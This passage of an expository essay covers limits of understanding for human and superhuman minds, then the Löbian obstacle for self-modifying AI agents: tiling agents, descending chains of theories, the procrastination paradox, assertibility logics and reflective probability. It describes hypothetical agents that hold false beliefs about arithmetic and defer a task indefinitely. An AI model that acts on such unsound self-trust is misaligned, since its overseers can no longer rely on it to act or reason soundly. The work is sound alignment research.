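Another participant in the discussion observes that people also understand things they have not computed. The Ackermann function grows so fast that nobody could write out its value for the inputs 5 and 5, but its definition takes three lines, and a student can prove that the calculation always ends. Understanding something and computing it are therefore different, and neither guarantees the other. This answers the objection from Carol, but it also removes much of the support that Turing's theorem seemed to give Egan, because the theorem ensures that Carol can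 run the tape, not that what the tape does has any description she could follow.

### Too little memory and too little time

Another objection is that a universal machine has an unlimited tape and a brain does not. Deutsch's defenders reply that people can make more memory whenever they need it. This reply is sound for storage, because only the tape has to be unlimited, and the part that reads it can be as small as Minsky's.

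Working memory is a more serious problem. One of Egan's commenters points out that understanding a complex relationship means keeping many things in mind at once. People can keep only a few, even with a notebook. Someone can check a long proof with two or three lines in view at a time and still not see why the theorem is true. People partly get around the limit by learning concepts. Once someone knows what a prime number is, Goldbach's conjecture takes up little room in their mind. No one knows whether every truth can be expressed in pieces that small.

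A participant in the discussion of Deutsch grants that he could come to understand anything if his brain gained new components gradually, but he doubts that his future self could explain it to him as he is now. He compares this to explaining to himself in kindergarten what group theory implies for semiconductors. At that age, he could have learned to manipulate the symbols without knowing why he was doing it. The comparison supports Egan at least as much as it supports the participant's doubt, because the child did learn the subject through ordinary growth and schooling.

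Time is the hardest of these limits to dismiss. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections. Suppose Carol's superintelligence had no more than that, each second of its thought took only ten steps per connection, and she worked through one step a second without sleeping. One second of its thought would take her about 32 million years, so if she had started at the Big Bang, she would have finished about seven minutes of its thought by now.

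Scott Aaronson agrees with Egan on the principle. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he rejects the idea that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to dogs. He compares it to the mistaken expectation that some machines are as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata, which have no tape and so cannot check whether an arbitrarily long row of brackets matches up. Computing power of this kind has a ceiling, and above a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other. He also imagines humans who think ten thousand times as fast as usual. Others could still understand the history these people made, but only by playing it "in extreme slow motion".

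At that rate, an ordinary person would need twenty-seven years to go through one day of the fast thinker's reasoning. A lifetime would cover about three days, and only if the faster mind is human and already thinks in human-sized steps. It would be odd to say that people understood a history when they could follow so little of it. Aaronson later wrote that he found it plausible that humans would eventually face questions about intelligences greater than their own. This is consistent with his earlier view, since a greater intelligence need not be incomprehensible.

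Deutsch answers that people could use the same fast hardware as their rivals. He accepts that nobody could solve some versions of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a list of cities) within the age of the universe, but that limit applies to aliens too. Faster hardware mostly helps with calculation, though. For example, a computer has checked the proof of the fifth Busy Beaver number, but no person has followed every case in it.

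Another of Egan's commenters mentions two chess programs, Chessmaster and Rybka. On the same computer, Rybka was about 400 rating points stronger, enough for an expected score of about ten points out of eleven. Given an astronomical amount of time, even a simple program could search every line of play to the end and never make a mistake. A theory of intelligence that ignores time would therefore treat the two programs as equals and leave out most of what intelligence is. Yet a person can understand why Rybka plays well without being able to play as fast, as its programmer presumably did. A principle that makes thinking fast may be quick to learn, so a shortage of time does not by itself put the principle out of reach. The theorems about bounded machines concern what such machines can compute or prove, which is a different matter.

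### Truths that human biology may close off

Some writers think that certain truths are beyond humans because of how their brains evolved. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn calls a mind closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never arrive at it. He argues that some property of the brain explains consciousness and that humans are closed to this property. People can't observe their brains through introspection or see experiences by looking at a brain, and the theories they build on perception only add further physical properties. McGinn insists that the property is natural and that a different kind of mind might grasp it. If so, Deutsch is wrong to treat such limits as an appeal to the supernatural.

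The linguist Noam Chomsky calls the questions that human minds are equipped to answer "problems" and the rest "mysteries". He thinks the inborn structure that lets a child learn a language from little evidence also restricts which languages the child can learn, and he expects the human ability to form scientific theories to have limits for the same reason. He points out that a rat can learn to run many mazes, but not one in which it has to turn at every prime-numbered junction. Douglas Hofstadter, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), suggests that human brains may be too weak to understand themselves. A giraffe's brain is built much like a human one but clearly can't understand itself, and if the human brain can't either, that may be an accident.

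These arguments don't depend on Gödel's incompleteness theorems. If they are sound, Egan is wrong about humans, but it doesn't follow that anything is beyond every finite mind. McGinn's argument is also about consciousness, so it would take a separate argument to show that humans can't understand some principle of intelligence.

Nobody can produce an example of a truth that humans could never understand, and it is hard to tell a mystery from a problem that is still unsolved. Rees, who calls his own view a hunch, expects science to reach its limits first in very complex systems such as brains, or in the geometry of string theory, where the mathematics may be too hard. Deutsch's view is also hard to test, because people would not notice the absence of an idea they were unable to have. The example of the rat in the prime-number maze does not settle the matter. Humans can solve the maze because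 they can count and state the rule. Egan thinks such tools are enough to understand everything else, but Chomsky thinks they have limits too.

### What more neurons might add

*What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), by Stephen Wolfram, the designer of the Wolfram Language, asks what a brain with 100 trillion neurons could do. Wolfram estimates that a human brain has about 100 billion neurons, which is enough for language that combines words into sentences, and that a cat's has about 100 million, which is apparently not enough. He agrees with Egan about computation, holding that systems above a low threshold are generally capable of computation as sophisticated as any.

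However, Wolfram thinks that brains do something narrower. They turn large amounts of sensory data into a few decisions and have no time to work through every step. For many processes, the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. But Wolfram argues that even these always contain "pockets of reducibility", where a shortcut exists. For example, an astronomer can calculate the date of an eclipse without following the Moon day by day. Concepts and laws of nature capture such shortcuts, and a bigger brain could hold more of them.

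Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, whereas artificial neural networks can form millions of internal concepts, most of which have no name in any language. A bigger brain would probably also have more working memory, and a mind that knew many subjects could notice analogies between distant ones. It might also find it easier to use operations that act on other operations. Wolfram's example is a command in his programming language that applies any operation repeatedly and lists the results. In his experience, people need to work with particular cases for months or years before they can use general constructs like this, and they can move up only one level of abstraction at a time.

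Much of this is compatible with Egan's view. Wolfram reports that most higher abstractions do not feel structurally different once he understands them, and that some constructs that used to seem abstruse can now be learned with education alone. He even suspects that combinators, a notation that builds every computation from a few symbols without variables, are beyond brains of any size. But he also suspects that some abstractions need a certain level of brainpower, and that humans may be blind to them, like a dog that catches only an occasional "sit" in a conversation about philosophy. His evidence is his own experience and the new abilities that neural networks gained as they grew. This evidence makes a further threshold conceivable but does not show that one exists.

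Wolfram adds that no finite brain will "go all the way", because the shortcuts never run out. This resembles Yudkowsky's view that there is always more to understand, and it has the same weakness, since there could be endlessly many shortcuts but only finitely many deep ones.

### What the view has to deny

Egan and Deutsch can accept all the incompleteness theorems, because the theorems limit all minds in the same way. An alien that reasons from a consistent theory has a Gödel sentence too, and if it never asserts a falsehood, it will establish only finitely many Busy Beaver numbers.

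The theorems set different limits for different minds, though. One sound reasoner can prove a Busy Beaver value that another never proves. This does not refute Egan, who claims only that humans could come to grips with what the aliens had to say, not that they could establish the same facts without help. The theorems apply to what a reasoner establishes from a fixed program with no new information. A human who listens to an alien receives new information, possibly including new axioms, and can then follow the alien's proofs line by line.

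Egan has to deny that an alien could have good grounds for an axiom and be unable to convey them to any human, however long they talked. Williamson suggests that creatures with different brains might find different axioms obvious, which could be such a case. Egan could say that humans could learn to see what the alien sees, but the incompleteness theorems do not show whether he would be right.

On this view, the weaker claim implies the stronger one for general minds, which it normally does not. If all general minds can grasp exactly the same principles, then any principle that one of them cannot grasp is beyond them all. So Egan has to reject Yudkowsky's scale without a top. Egan's view is still compatible with the stronger claim, but Deutsch's is not, because Deutsch also holds that the world is explicable.

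## Whether self-improvement needs an endless supply of new principles

If the scale of minds has no top, as Yudkowsky thinks, a mind could try to move up it by creating a successor, either by rewriting itself or by building a better mind. A human listening to an alien can stop and ask questions, but a mind has to decide whether its successor's reasoning is reliable before handing over to it.

The theorems of Gödel and Löb suggest that it would need more and more principles to do this. Nobody seems to have published the argument in full, but its parts are familiar, and they fit together like this:

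1. A mind that improves itself must have good grounds to trust its successor's reasoning.
2. No consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves its own soundness, so a mind cannot prove the soundness of a successor whose theory includes its own.
3. Each time the mind comes to trust a stronger successor, it therefore needs a principle that it could not derive.
4. Improvement can continue without end, so these principles never end, and no finite mind has them all.

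The conclusion is a version of the weaker claim. It doesn't support the stronger one, because another finite mind may have any given principle that this mind lacks.

The second premise is a theorem, but the other steps are open to doubt. If a theory T proved all the reflection principles of a larger theory, it would also prove all of its own, because the larger theory proves everything that T proves. By Löb's theorem, T would then be inconsistent.

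### Adding axioms without end

In 1939 Turing studied what happens if someone keeps adding the missing principle. Stage 0 is Peano arithmetic. Stage 1 adds the axiom that stage 0 is consistent, stage 2 adds the axiom that stage 1 is consistent, and so on. Stage ω comes after all the finite stages and combines their axioms. It cannot prove its own consistency either, so stage ω + 1 adds that, and the process continues through the infinite ordinals.

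Turing showed that whenever every whole number passes a given mechanical test, some sequence of these theories proves that they all do at stage ω + 1. Goldbach's conjecture, if true, can be proved this way.

Stage ω has infinitely many axioms, so a program has to list them. The proof uses a program that also searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. As long as it finds none, it lists the axioms of the finite stages. If it finds one, it adds the axiom "the theory that this program lists is consistent". Stage ω + 1 adds the axiom that stage ω is consistent, as usual, and can then prove the conjecture in a few lines. If there were a counterexample, stage ω would prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. That contradicts the new axiom, so there is no counterexample.

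No mathematician could settle Goldbach's conjecture this way. The program lists the intended axioms only if the conjecture is true, so a mathematician must know whether it is true before deciding whether to trust stage ω + 1. Insight is now needed to choose the program that lists the axioms, rather than to find the axioms themselves.

Solomon Feferman extended the result in 1962 by replacing the consistency statements with stronger reflection principles. He proved that every true statement of arithmetic has a sequence that eventually proves it. But the same limitation remains, because no program can list enough trustworthy sequences to cover all the truths. If one could, another program could collect their theorems and list exactly the true statements of arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

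Turing's and Feferman's results only partly support the third and fourth steps. The supply of axioms is endless, but long stretches of them come from repeating a single rule, which is to accept the consistency of whatever one already accepts. Repeating one rule hardly yields infinitely many principles. A reasoner needs a new idea only to find a new way of continuing the list and to see that it is legitimate. Gentzen's form of induction is one such idea, but the Goldbach sequence shows that the choice of a list can also hide an ordinary fact about numbers.

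### The Löbian obstacle

In the 2013 MIRI paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff turned the second premise into a problem about agents. A set of properties "tiles" if agents that have them will not change them when they modify themselves, according to *seeking collaborators*, a call for work on the problem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether the habit of acting only on proof can tile.

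Suppose agent A₀ reasons with a theory T and acts only if it can prove that the action will achieve its goal G. It considers building a faster agent, A₁, with the same theory and rule.

1. A₁ performs an action b only if T proves "if A₁ does b, then G". A₀ knows this from A₁'s program.
2. A₀ also knows, let us suppose, that A₁ will find some action that meets this condition.
3. A₀ can therefore prove that if it builds A₁, then A₁ will do some b for which T proves "if A₁ does b, then G".
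4. Before it may build A₁, however, A₀ has to prove "if I build A₁, then G".
5. To get from the third line to the fourth, A₀ needs a reflection principle: if T proves "if A₁ does b, then G", then this is true. It needs the principle for every b that A₁ might choose.
6. By Löb's theorem, T proves this principle for a given b only if it already proves "if A₁ does b, then G".

A₀ would therefore have to prove in advance that every action A₁ might choose leads to the goal. If it could do that, it would have little reason to build A₁, since a smarter successor is meant to find good actions its maker could not. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the aim as trusting a future self to pursue one's goals without being able to predict exactly what it will do. This is called Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

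The obstacle disappears if the successor has a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each later theory add the reflection principles of the one before, in a form that covers every value of a variable at once. An agent that starts with T₅ can approve a successor with T₄, which can approve one with T₃, and so on. The sixth agent has only Peano arithmetic, so it cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, which the first five could. It also cannot approve a successor with the same theory, though it could approve one with fewer induction axioms, which would be weaker still.

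An agent can easily have far more than five levels. A short program can generate the axioms of level 10¹⁰⁰, and an agent at that level could replace itself every second until long after the stars had burned out. An agent at level ω can choose any finite level for its successor, but it must choose one, and that choice limits how many handovers can follow. Every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps, even if it starts at an infinite ordinal.

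### Chains in which each theory trusts the next

*Tiling Agents* also contains constructions in which trust never runs out. One is an infinite sequence of theories that uses a statement about set theory. The logician Albert Visser built a chain with the same device, and *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) proves that it works.

With Peano arithmetic as the base, T₀ consists of Peano arithmetic and the reflection principles of T₁, T₁ consists of Peano arithmetic and the reflection principles of T₂, and so on. But if some number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the usual set theory, then Tₙ is only Peano arithmetic. Assuming that ZF is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, this exception never applies and the chain never ends.

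T₀'s consistency is not obvious, because T₀ rests on infinitely many later theories. The proof uses ZF. If ZF were inconsistent, the chain would stop somewhere, so T₀ would be Peano arithmetic with finitely many layers of reflection, whose consistency ZF can prove. ZF therefore proves "if ZF is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent". If T₀ were inconsistent, ZF could prove that by calculation, and so would prove its own consistency, contradicting Gödel's second theorem.

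However, every theory in the chain proves the false statement that ZF is inconsistent. To see why, let Uₙ be Tₙ with the added axiom that ZF is consistent. Each Uₙ then proves that the next one is consistent. Let V be Peano arithmetic with the axiom "some Uₙ is consistent". In V, we can prove that this Uₙ proves the consistency of the next, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent with the statement "some Uₙ is consistent". Peano arithmetic with that statement is V, so V proves its own consistency and must be inconsistent. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that every Uₙ is inconsistent, and since it proves only truths, every Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent.

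*The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky's note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, reports a more general theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite series extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model is an interpretation with extra "numbers" larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a model, one of these extra numbers can count as a proof that ZF is inconsistent, even though no real proof exists. The theorem assumes that arithmetic can define the series, as it can define any series that a program lists.

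Weaker kinds of trust behave differently. According to Łełyk and Walsh, the results for chains that a program can list are:

| What each theory proves about the next | Whether such a chain exists |
|---|---|
| It is consistent | Yes, even with sound theories |
| It is 1-consistent: any program that it proves will halt does halt | Yes, with 1-consistent theories |
| It is 2-consistent: any guesser that it proves will settle on an answer does settle | Not with 2-consistent theories |

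*Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018) proves the negative result. It uses an equivalent definition, in which a theory is 2-consistent if it does not contradict any true statement of the form "for every n, some number has a certain checkable relation to n". Suppose that a program lists a chain of 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. The statement that all these proofs exist is true and has this form, so the first theory can add it without contradiction. With this addition, the first theory proves that the rest of the list is also a chain of this kind. So the existence of such a chain implies that its existence is consistent, and a theory that assumed such a chain exists would prove its own consistency. The argument does not rule out the first two kinds of chain, because a theory that is only 1-consistent may contradict the added statement.

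For some goals, an agent needs only the first kind of trust. Suppose the goal is that nothing harmful ever happens in a world that a program can simulate. If the successor's theory is consistent and proves that the successor's action is harmless, then the action is harmless. Otherwise the harm would occur at some definite step, and the theory would also prove this by calculation, making it inconsistent. An agent with this goal can therefore approve a successor after proving that the successor's theory is consistent, provided that the successor does no harm when it finds no proof. Sound agents could continue this forever, although each would have a weaker theory than the last. They could not know in advance by elementary means that the process would continue, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove of any such chain that every theory in it proves the consistency of the next.

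If each theory in a sequence proves that the next is sound for statements about sets of numbers, the sequence must end, however complicated it is. *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (2021) assigns each theory an ordinal and shows that a theory that proves another sound in this sense always has the larger ordinal. An endless sequence would therefore give an endless descent in the ordinals, which is impossible. For 2-consistency, Łełyk and Walsh find that some endless sequences exist that no program can list, depending on how each theory identifies the next. An agent could hardly use such a sequence.

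Łełyk and Walsh also point out that the known chains generally rely on self-reference or other ad hoc tricks, and that it may be impossible to define one using only natural theories. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) tries to explain why natural theories never seem to form an infinite descending chain. A designer who wants every agent to use axioms that mathematicians have independent reasons to accept may therefore be limited to finitely many handovers.

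### Putting the task off for ever

Agents that reason with Visser's kind of chain can trust one another's proofs about any goal, which leads to a paradox. Someone has to press a button at some time, and it does not matter when. A different agent is in charge each day, and it waits if it can prove that waiting is acceptable. Today's agent reasons as follows:

1. Tomorrow's agent can always press the button itself, so it will find an acceptable action.
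2. It will take an action only if it has proved that someone will then press the button.
3. What it proves is true.
4. Someone will therefore press the button even if today's agent waits.

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that every later agent can reason in the same way, so no agent ever presses the button. When the chain is built on ZF, each agent has proved that ZF is inconsistent. It therefore wrongly expects the chain to reach an agent that has only Peano arithmetic, cannot trust its successor and has to press the button, but no such agent exists.

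Sound theories avoid the paradox because they cannot prove that somebody will press a button that nobody ever presses. According to *Embedded Agency*, agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while agents that do so without a reason tend to be consistent but unsound, and may put things off forever.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum post finds the paradox hard to take seriously, because many ways of reasoning fail on infinite decision problems and such situations seem unlikely. A deadline does remove the problem, since the last agent before it cannot leave the button to anyone else. But the agents have also wrongly proved that a program that searches for a contradiction in ZF will halt. This error has nothing to do with deadlines, and it gives a designer reason to worry about what else the agents might prove.

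### Trust for an unknown number of steps

The other construction in *Tiling Agents* is parametric polymorphism, named after a programming technique in which the same code works for any type of data. The agents share one theory, which has an extra symbol κ (the Greek letter kappa) for a whole number whose value they do not know. In a simple version of the idea, the theory consists of Peano arithmetic and, for every statement A, the axiom

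if κ > 0 and this theory proves A, then A is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

Suppose the goal is to stay safe for the next κ steps, and each agent builds its successor one step after it starts. If κ is 0, the first agent has nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, it can check that the first step is safe. Its successor will act only if the theory proves that the action keeps things safe for κ steps. By the axiom, things will then stay safe for at least κ − 1 steps, which with the first step makes κ. The agent may therefore build a successor with exactly the same theory, and the successor may do the same.

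The axioms here are true for every value of κ. If κ is 0, they are true because their condition fails. If everything the theory proves is true when κ is 5, then the axioms are true when κ is 6, and the same step works for every number. So the agents stay safe for ever. Someone outside the theory can conclude this, but the agents can prove it only for κ steps.

This approach limits which goals the agent can hand over to a successor. If the agent could prove that κ is greater than 0, the axiom would give it every reflection principle for statements that do not mention κ, and by Löb's theorem the theory would be inconsistent. The agent therefore has to allow for the case in which κ is 0 and its successor's proofs guarantee nothing. It can still hand over the task of avoiding harm, because when no steps remain there is nothing left to avoid. But it cannot use this argument to hand over the task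 of pressing a button, so it has to press the button itself. This prevents procrastination, but it also prevents the agent from leaving a task it does not know how to complete to a smarter successor.

### Acting on what is assertible

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, proposes to change what an agent needs to know before it acts. Weaver starts with a machine M that builds an assistant to prove theorems. Both reason with a theory S. M may perform some action once it knows that a statement A is true. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, M still may not act, because it cannot infer A from the fact that S proves A. It has to obtain the proof and check every line, even though it already knows that the proof will pass. Some proofs are too long to write out, although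 a short argument shows that they exist.

A designer could let M act on "S proves A" as well as on A. This solves the assistant problem, but Weaver shows that M may still be unable to prove that A(n) is true for all n, even when it can prove that S proves A(n) for each number n. An example is the statement that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in S. If n does not encode one, S can confirm this by calculation. If n does, S is inconsistent and proves everything. This reasoning can be carried out in S, so S proves that each instance is provable. If S could then conclude that all the instances are true, it would prove its own consistency.

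Weaver adds a symbol for "is assertible" to the language, which means roughly that a statement has a perfect rational justification. One axiom allows the step from A to "A is assertible", but no general rule allows the reverse. For statements that mention assertibility, he also gives up the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false.

The reason is a variant of the liar paradox. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L is true, the axiom makes it assertible, which contradicts L, so L is false. If "L is assertible" implied L, the falsity of L would show that L is not assertible. But that is L itself, so L would also be true. Without that implication, the argument stops before reaching a contradiction. The law of excluded middle would cause a similar problem, because it would make a contradiction assertible.

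With these restrictions, the system can prove that all of its own theorems are assertible. Weaver then adds the box rule, which lets the agent do anything on the basis of "A is assertible" that it may do on the basis of A. M can now act on its assistant's report. If S is sound, the system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible, so the rule does not mislead M about arithmetic. It is not enough for S to be consistent, because if S is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

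M never proves that its theorems are true. It relies instead on the box rule, which M's designer has to install on the assumption that S is sound. This supports the third premise, because M needs something that it could not derive. But it needs only this one rule, which covers every later theorem that M or its assistant proves.

Approving a successor that acts on its own is harder, because M would have to approve everything the successor might decide to do. Weaver gives each agent a slightly different standard. The first agent must prove that its action makes a certain statement true, which consists of "it is assertible that" repeated κ₁ times, followed by "someone will achieve the goal". Its successor must prove the same with κ₂ repetitions, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, and the sequence continues without end. Whole numbers cannot keep decreasing for ever, so the symbols cannot all stand for ordinary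 numbers. This causes no contradiction, because any single proof uses only finitely many of the symbols.

This resembles the infinite chains, and it seems to allow procrastination too. The first agent has to know that its successor will act in some way, but activating a third agent counts as acting, so each agent could do nothing except activate the next. Weaver writes that both constructions in *Tiling Agents* have a "nonstandard flavor", that his own is nonstandard as well, and that the problem as posed is unlikely to have a standard solution. He suggests instead letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite.

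### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, tries to avoid the obstacle by giving up a different rule. Logics of knowledge usually include these four:

- Truth: whatever the agent knows is true.
- Necessitation: the agent knows everything that the logic proves.
- Distribution: if the agent knows A and knows that A implies B, it knows B.
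- Positive introspection: if the agent knows A, it knows that it knows A.

In a language with self-referential sentences, the last three are enough to derive Löb's theorem with "the agent knows" in place of "the theory proves". By this version of the theorem, an agent that knows "if I know A, then A is true" also knows A. Truth and necessitation guarantee that the agent knows this conditional for every A, so it would know every statement, including contradictions. Ahrenbach gives up positive introspection for both knowledge and belief. His agents can know something without knowing that they know it, which he considers realistic for beings with limited information. He also requires that an agent believe only what, as far as it can tell, it might know.

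This blocks the derivation of Löb's theorem, but a contradiction like the one in Reinhardt's proof remains. Let N be the sentence "the agent does not know N". The truth rule implies that the agent cannot know N, so the logic proves N. Necessitation then implies that the agent does know N, which is a contradiction. This argument uses truth and necessitation but not positive introspection. Ahrenbach's logic of knowledge therefore avoids the contradiction only if its language contains no sentences like N, and he insists that a logic for humanlike agents must include them. The argument does not work for belief, because a belief may be false.

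Ahrenbach considers giving up the truth rule instead, but leaves that for others because it would break with the whole history of Western philosophy. Weaver in effect does give it up, since his agents cannot generally infer that what is assertible is true. His choice, unlike Ahrenbach's, removes the contradiction.

### Which premises survive

None of these constructions refutes the second premise, because the agents either prove something weaker than the full soundness of their successors or use theories with false theorems.

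The first premise is true only if trust can mean less than a proof of soundness. An agent whose only goal is to avoid harm needs only consistency. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, also credit Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Embedded Agency* notes that the results so far cover only limited kinds of agents, such as those that accept any action they can prove is good enough.

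A mind may also be able to improve while leaving the part that makes its final judgements unchanged. In a comment under *seeking collaborators*, a commenter says they would be more excited about research that assumes a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that stays the same while the rest of the system becomes very powerful. A theorem prover could work like this if it kept one small proof checker and rewrote only the program that searches for proofs. The old checker would still examine every proof, so the system would never need to prove the new search program sound. The drawback, which Weaver describes, is that the checker must go through every line.

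The third premise holds for one kind of improvement, the adoption of stronger axioms. An agent that demands a proof of soundness can never approve such a change, because its current theory would have to prove the soundness of a theory that contains the current one. In the constructions above, agents approve successors with weaker theories or, under restrictions, with the same theory. People do adopt stronger axioms, but for reasons other than a proof from their existing axioms. An agent can also become faster, remember more, learn about the world and find better strategies without any new axioms. The premise does not apply to these improvements, which seem to make up most of what people would call becoming more intelligent.

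The fourth step fails for a different reason. Even an agent that needs new levels of trust can get very many of them from a single short rule, as the agent at level 10¹⁰⁰ does. Turing's sequences show that no one program captures every legitimate way to continue, so a defender of the argument can say that each new way is a new principle and that no finite mind has them all. The defender would then have to show that an agent lacking one of these principles is worse at something other than proving theories sound.

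## Whether a mind can trust its own reasoning by being uncertain about it

The agents in *Tiling Agents* approve a successor only after proving that it will do what they want, and Löb's theorem limits how strong the successor's theory can be. People trust their own reasoning without such a proof. A mathematician who knows she makes mistakes may still be 95 per cent sure that the next theorem she publishes will be true, before she knows which theorem it is. Since 2013 several researchers, many of them connected with MIRI, have studied what a reasoner can believe about itself if its beliefs are probabilities.

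### A language that contains its own probabilities

Tarski's theorem holds because a language that could pick out its own true sentences could also express the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász describe the usual responses in an excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). One is to discuss the truth of a language only in a richer language. Another is to let the liar sentence be neither true nor false, but then many harmless sentences about the language also lack a truth value. Their own paper, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", proposes that a language can at least contain a symbol for the probability a reasoner gives to each of the language's sentences.

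These probabilities have to fit together. An assignment P is coherent if it behaves as though someone had drawn a complete and consistent description of the world at random, with P(φ) as the chance that φ is true in it. *Walkthrough of definability of truth*, a LessWrong post that explains the paper, gives three rules that are meant to amount to the same thing:

- P(φ) = 1 if φ is a logical truth
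- P(φ) = 0 if φ is a contradiction
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not-ψ)

Commenters could not derive from these rules even that "φ and ψ" is as probable as "ψ and φ", and noticed that the rules should also require equivalent sentences to have equal probabilities.

The reasoner's language also contains the symbol P, which should stand for the reasoner's own probabilities. The reasoner cannot be certain of the exact value of every one, though ideally it would be. Let L be the sentence "P(L) is less than 1". If P(L) were less than 1 and the reasoner were certain of that, it would be certain of L, so P(L) would be 1. If P(L) were 1 and the reasoner were certain of that, it would be certain that L is false, so P(L) would be 0.

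The paper's reflection principle requires slightly less. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The reasoner can therefore locate P(φ) within arbitrarily narrow bounds, but it may be unsure of the exact value. Let H be the sentence "P(H) is less than one half". If P(H) were less than one half, the reasoner would be certain of this and therefore of H, so P(H) would be 1. If P(H) were more than one half, the reasoner would be certain that H is false, so P(H) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(H) must be exactly one half. The reasoner is certain that the value lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any closer bounds around one half, but it gives probability one half to H, which states that the value is below one half.

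In the existence proof, an assignment Q is accurate about an assignment P if Q gives probability 1 to every true statement of the form a < P(φ) < b. For every coherent P, some coherent Q is accurate about P, because the original theory puts no conditions on the new symbol and so lets it stand for any assignment. The reflection principle requires an assignment that is accurate about *itself*.

For the sentence H alone, the graph of Q(H) against P(H) is a step. Q(H) must be 1 if P(H) is below one half and 0 if P(H) is above one half, and it can be anything from 0 to 1 if P(H) is exactly one half. The diagonal line where Q(H) equals P(H) crosses the step's vertical edge at one half. A general version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a crossing for all sentences at once. The theorem applies because any mixture of assignments that are accurate about P is also accurate about P,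 and because if Q stays accurate about P as both approach limits, the limit of Q is accurate about the limit of P.

*How to express self-referential probability*, by the philosopher Catrin Campbell-Moore, adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth. It gives some sentences only a range of probabilities, which can be as wide as 0 to 1, whereas the fixed-point approach gives every sentence a single number.

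### False beliefs about oneself

The reasoner also has some false beliefs about itself. By the same argument as for H, P(L) is 1. The reasoner is therefore certain that P(L) is *less* than 1, which is false. It is also certain that P(L) is greater than 0.9, 0.99 and every other fraction below 1. No ordinary number is below 1 and above all these fractions, so the reasoner's picture of the world must include nonstandard numbers, as the models of the infinite chains of theories do. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses this argument to prove that every coherent assignment that obeys the principle gives probability 0 to the standard models of arithmetic.

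The proof relies on countable additivity, which implies that if infinitely many statements each have probability 1, they are all true together with probability 1. The same post constructs a measure that is not countably additive, covers only standard models and obeys a version of the reflection principle.

A further limit resembles Gödel's second theorem. Let R be the statement "my probabilities are coherent and obey the reflection principle". Any assignment that satisfies R must give L probability 1. The reasoner can follow the short argument for this, so it knows that if R is true, then P(L) is 1 and L is false. Since it is certain of L, it gives R probability 0, even though R is true.

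*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* establishes this result by a similar argument. It also reports, without a proof, that a coherent assignment can be certain that it satisfies R if it does not in fact obey the principle, much as a theory can prove its own consistency if it is inconsistent. The work behind the post began with the hope that a reasoner could start with a small probability that it is reliable and raise it step by step, but no amount of evidence raises a probability of 0. A weaker principle, which requires only that the reasoner's estimates of its own estimates be right on average, may avoid the problem. The reasoner may be able to satisfy that principle and be certain that it does.

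An error smaller than every positive fraction can still do harm. In the procrastination paradox, where nobody ever presses a button, belief in nonstandard numbers lets each agent expect someone to press it on a "day" after every real one. A commenter on the post was looking for a way around a proof that probabilistic agents can procrastinate too.

No program can compute an assignment of this kind, even roughly. Suppose a program could estimate every probability to within 0.1. Then another program, D, could use it to estimate the probability of "D prints 0". If the estimate is above one half, D prints 1, and otherwise it prints 0. Arithmetic can prove which number D prints, so the sentence has probability 1 or 0. But D always does the opposite of what the estimate suggests, as in the proof for the halting problem, so the estimate is off by at least one half. This argument does not use the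 reflection principle, so it rules out a program for any coherent assignment that gives probability 1 to the theorems of arithmetic.

### Prices that no trader can exploit

A coherent reasoner recognizes every logical consequence of its beliefs at once, which no program can do. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues propose a standard that a program can meet. They imagine a market in which people trade shares in mathematical sentences. A share pays 1 if its sentence is true, so its price serves as the probability that the sentence is true.

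Each day, one program adds a few theorems to a growing list and another sets the prices. A trader is a program that decides how many shares to buy or sell, and its order must change gradually as the price changes. Its holdings are valued under every assignment of true or false to sentences that the theorems listed so far don't rule out. The trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are not. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n is at most some fixed power of n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines a logical inductor as a market that no efficient trader exploits. For any program that lists theorems, some program can set prices that meet this standard.

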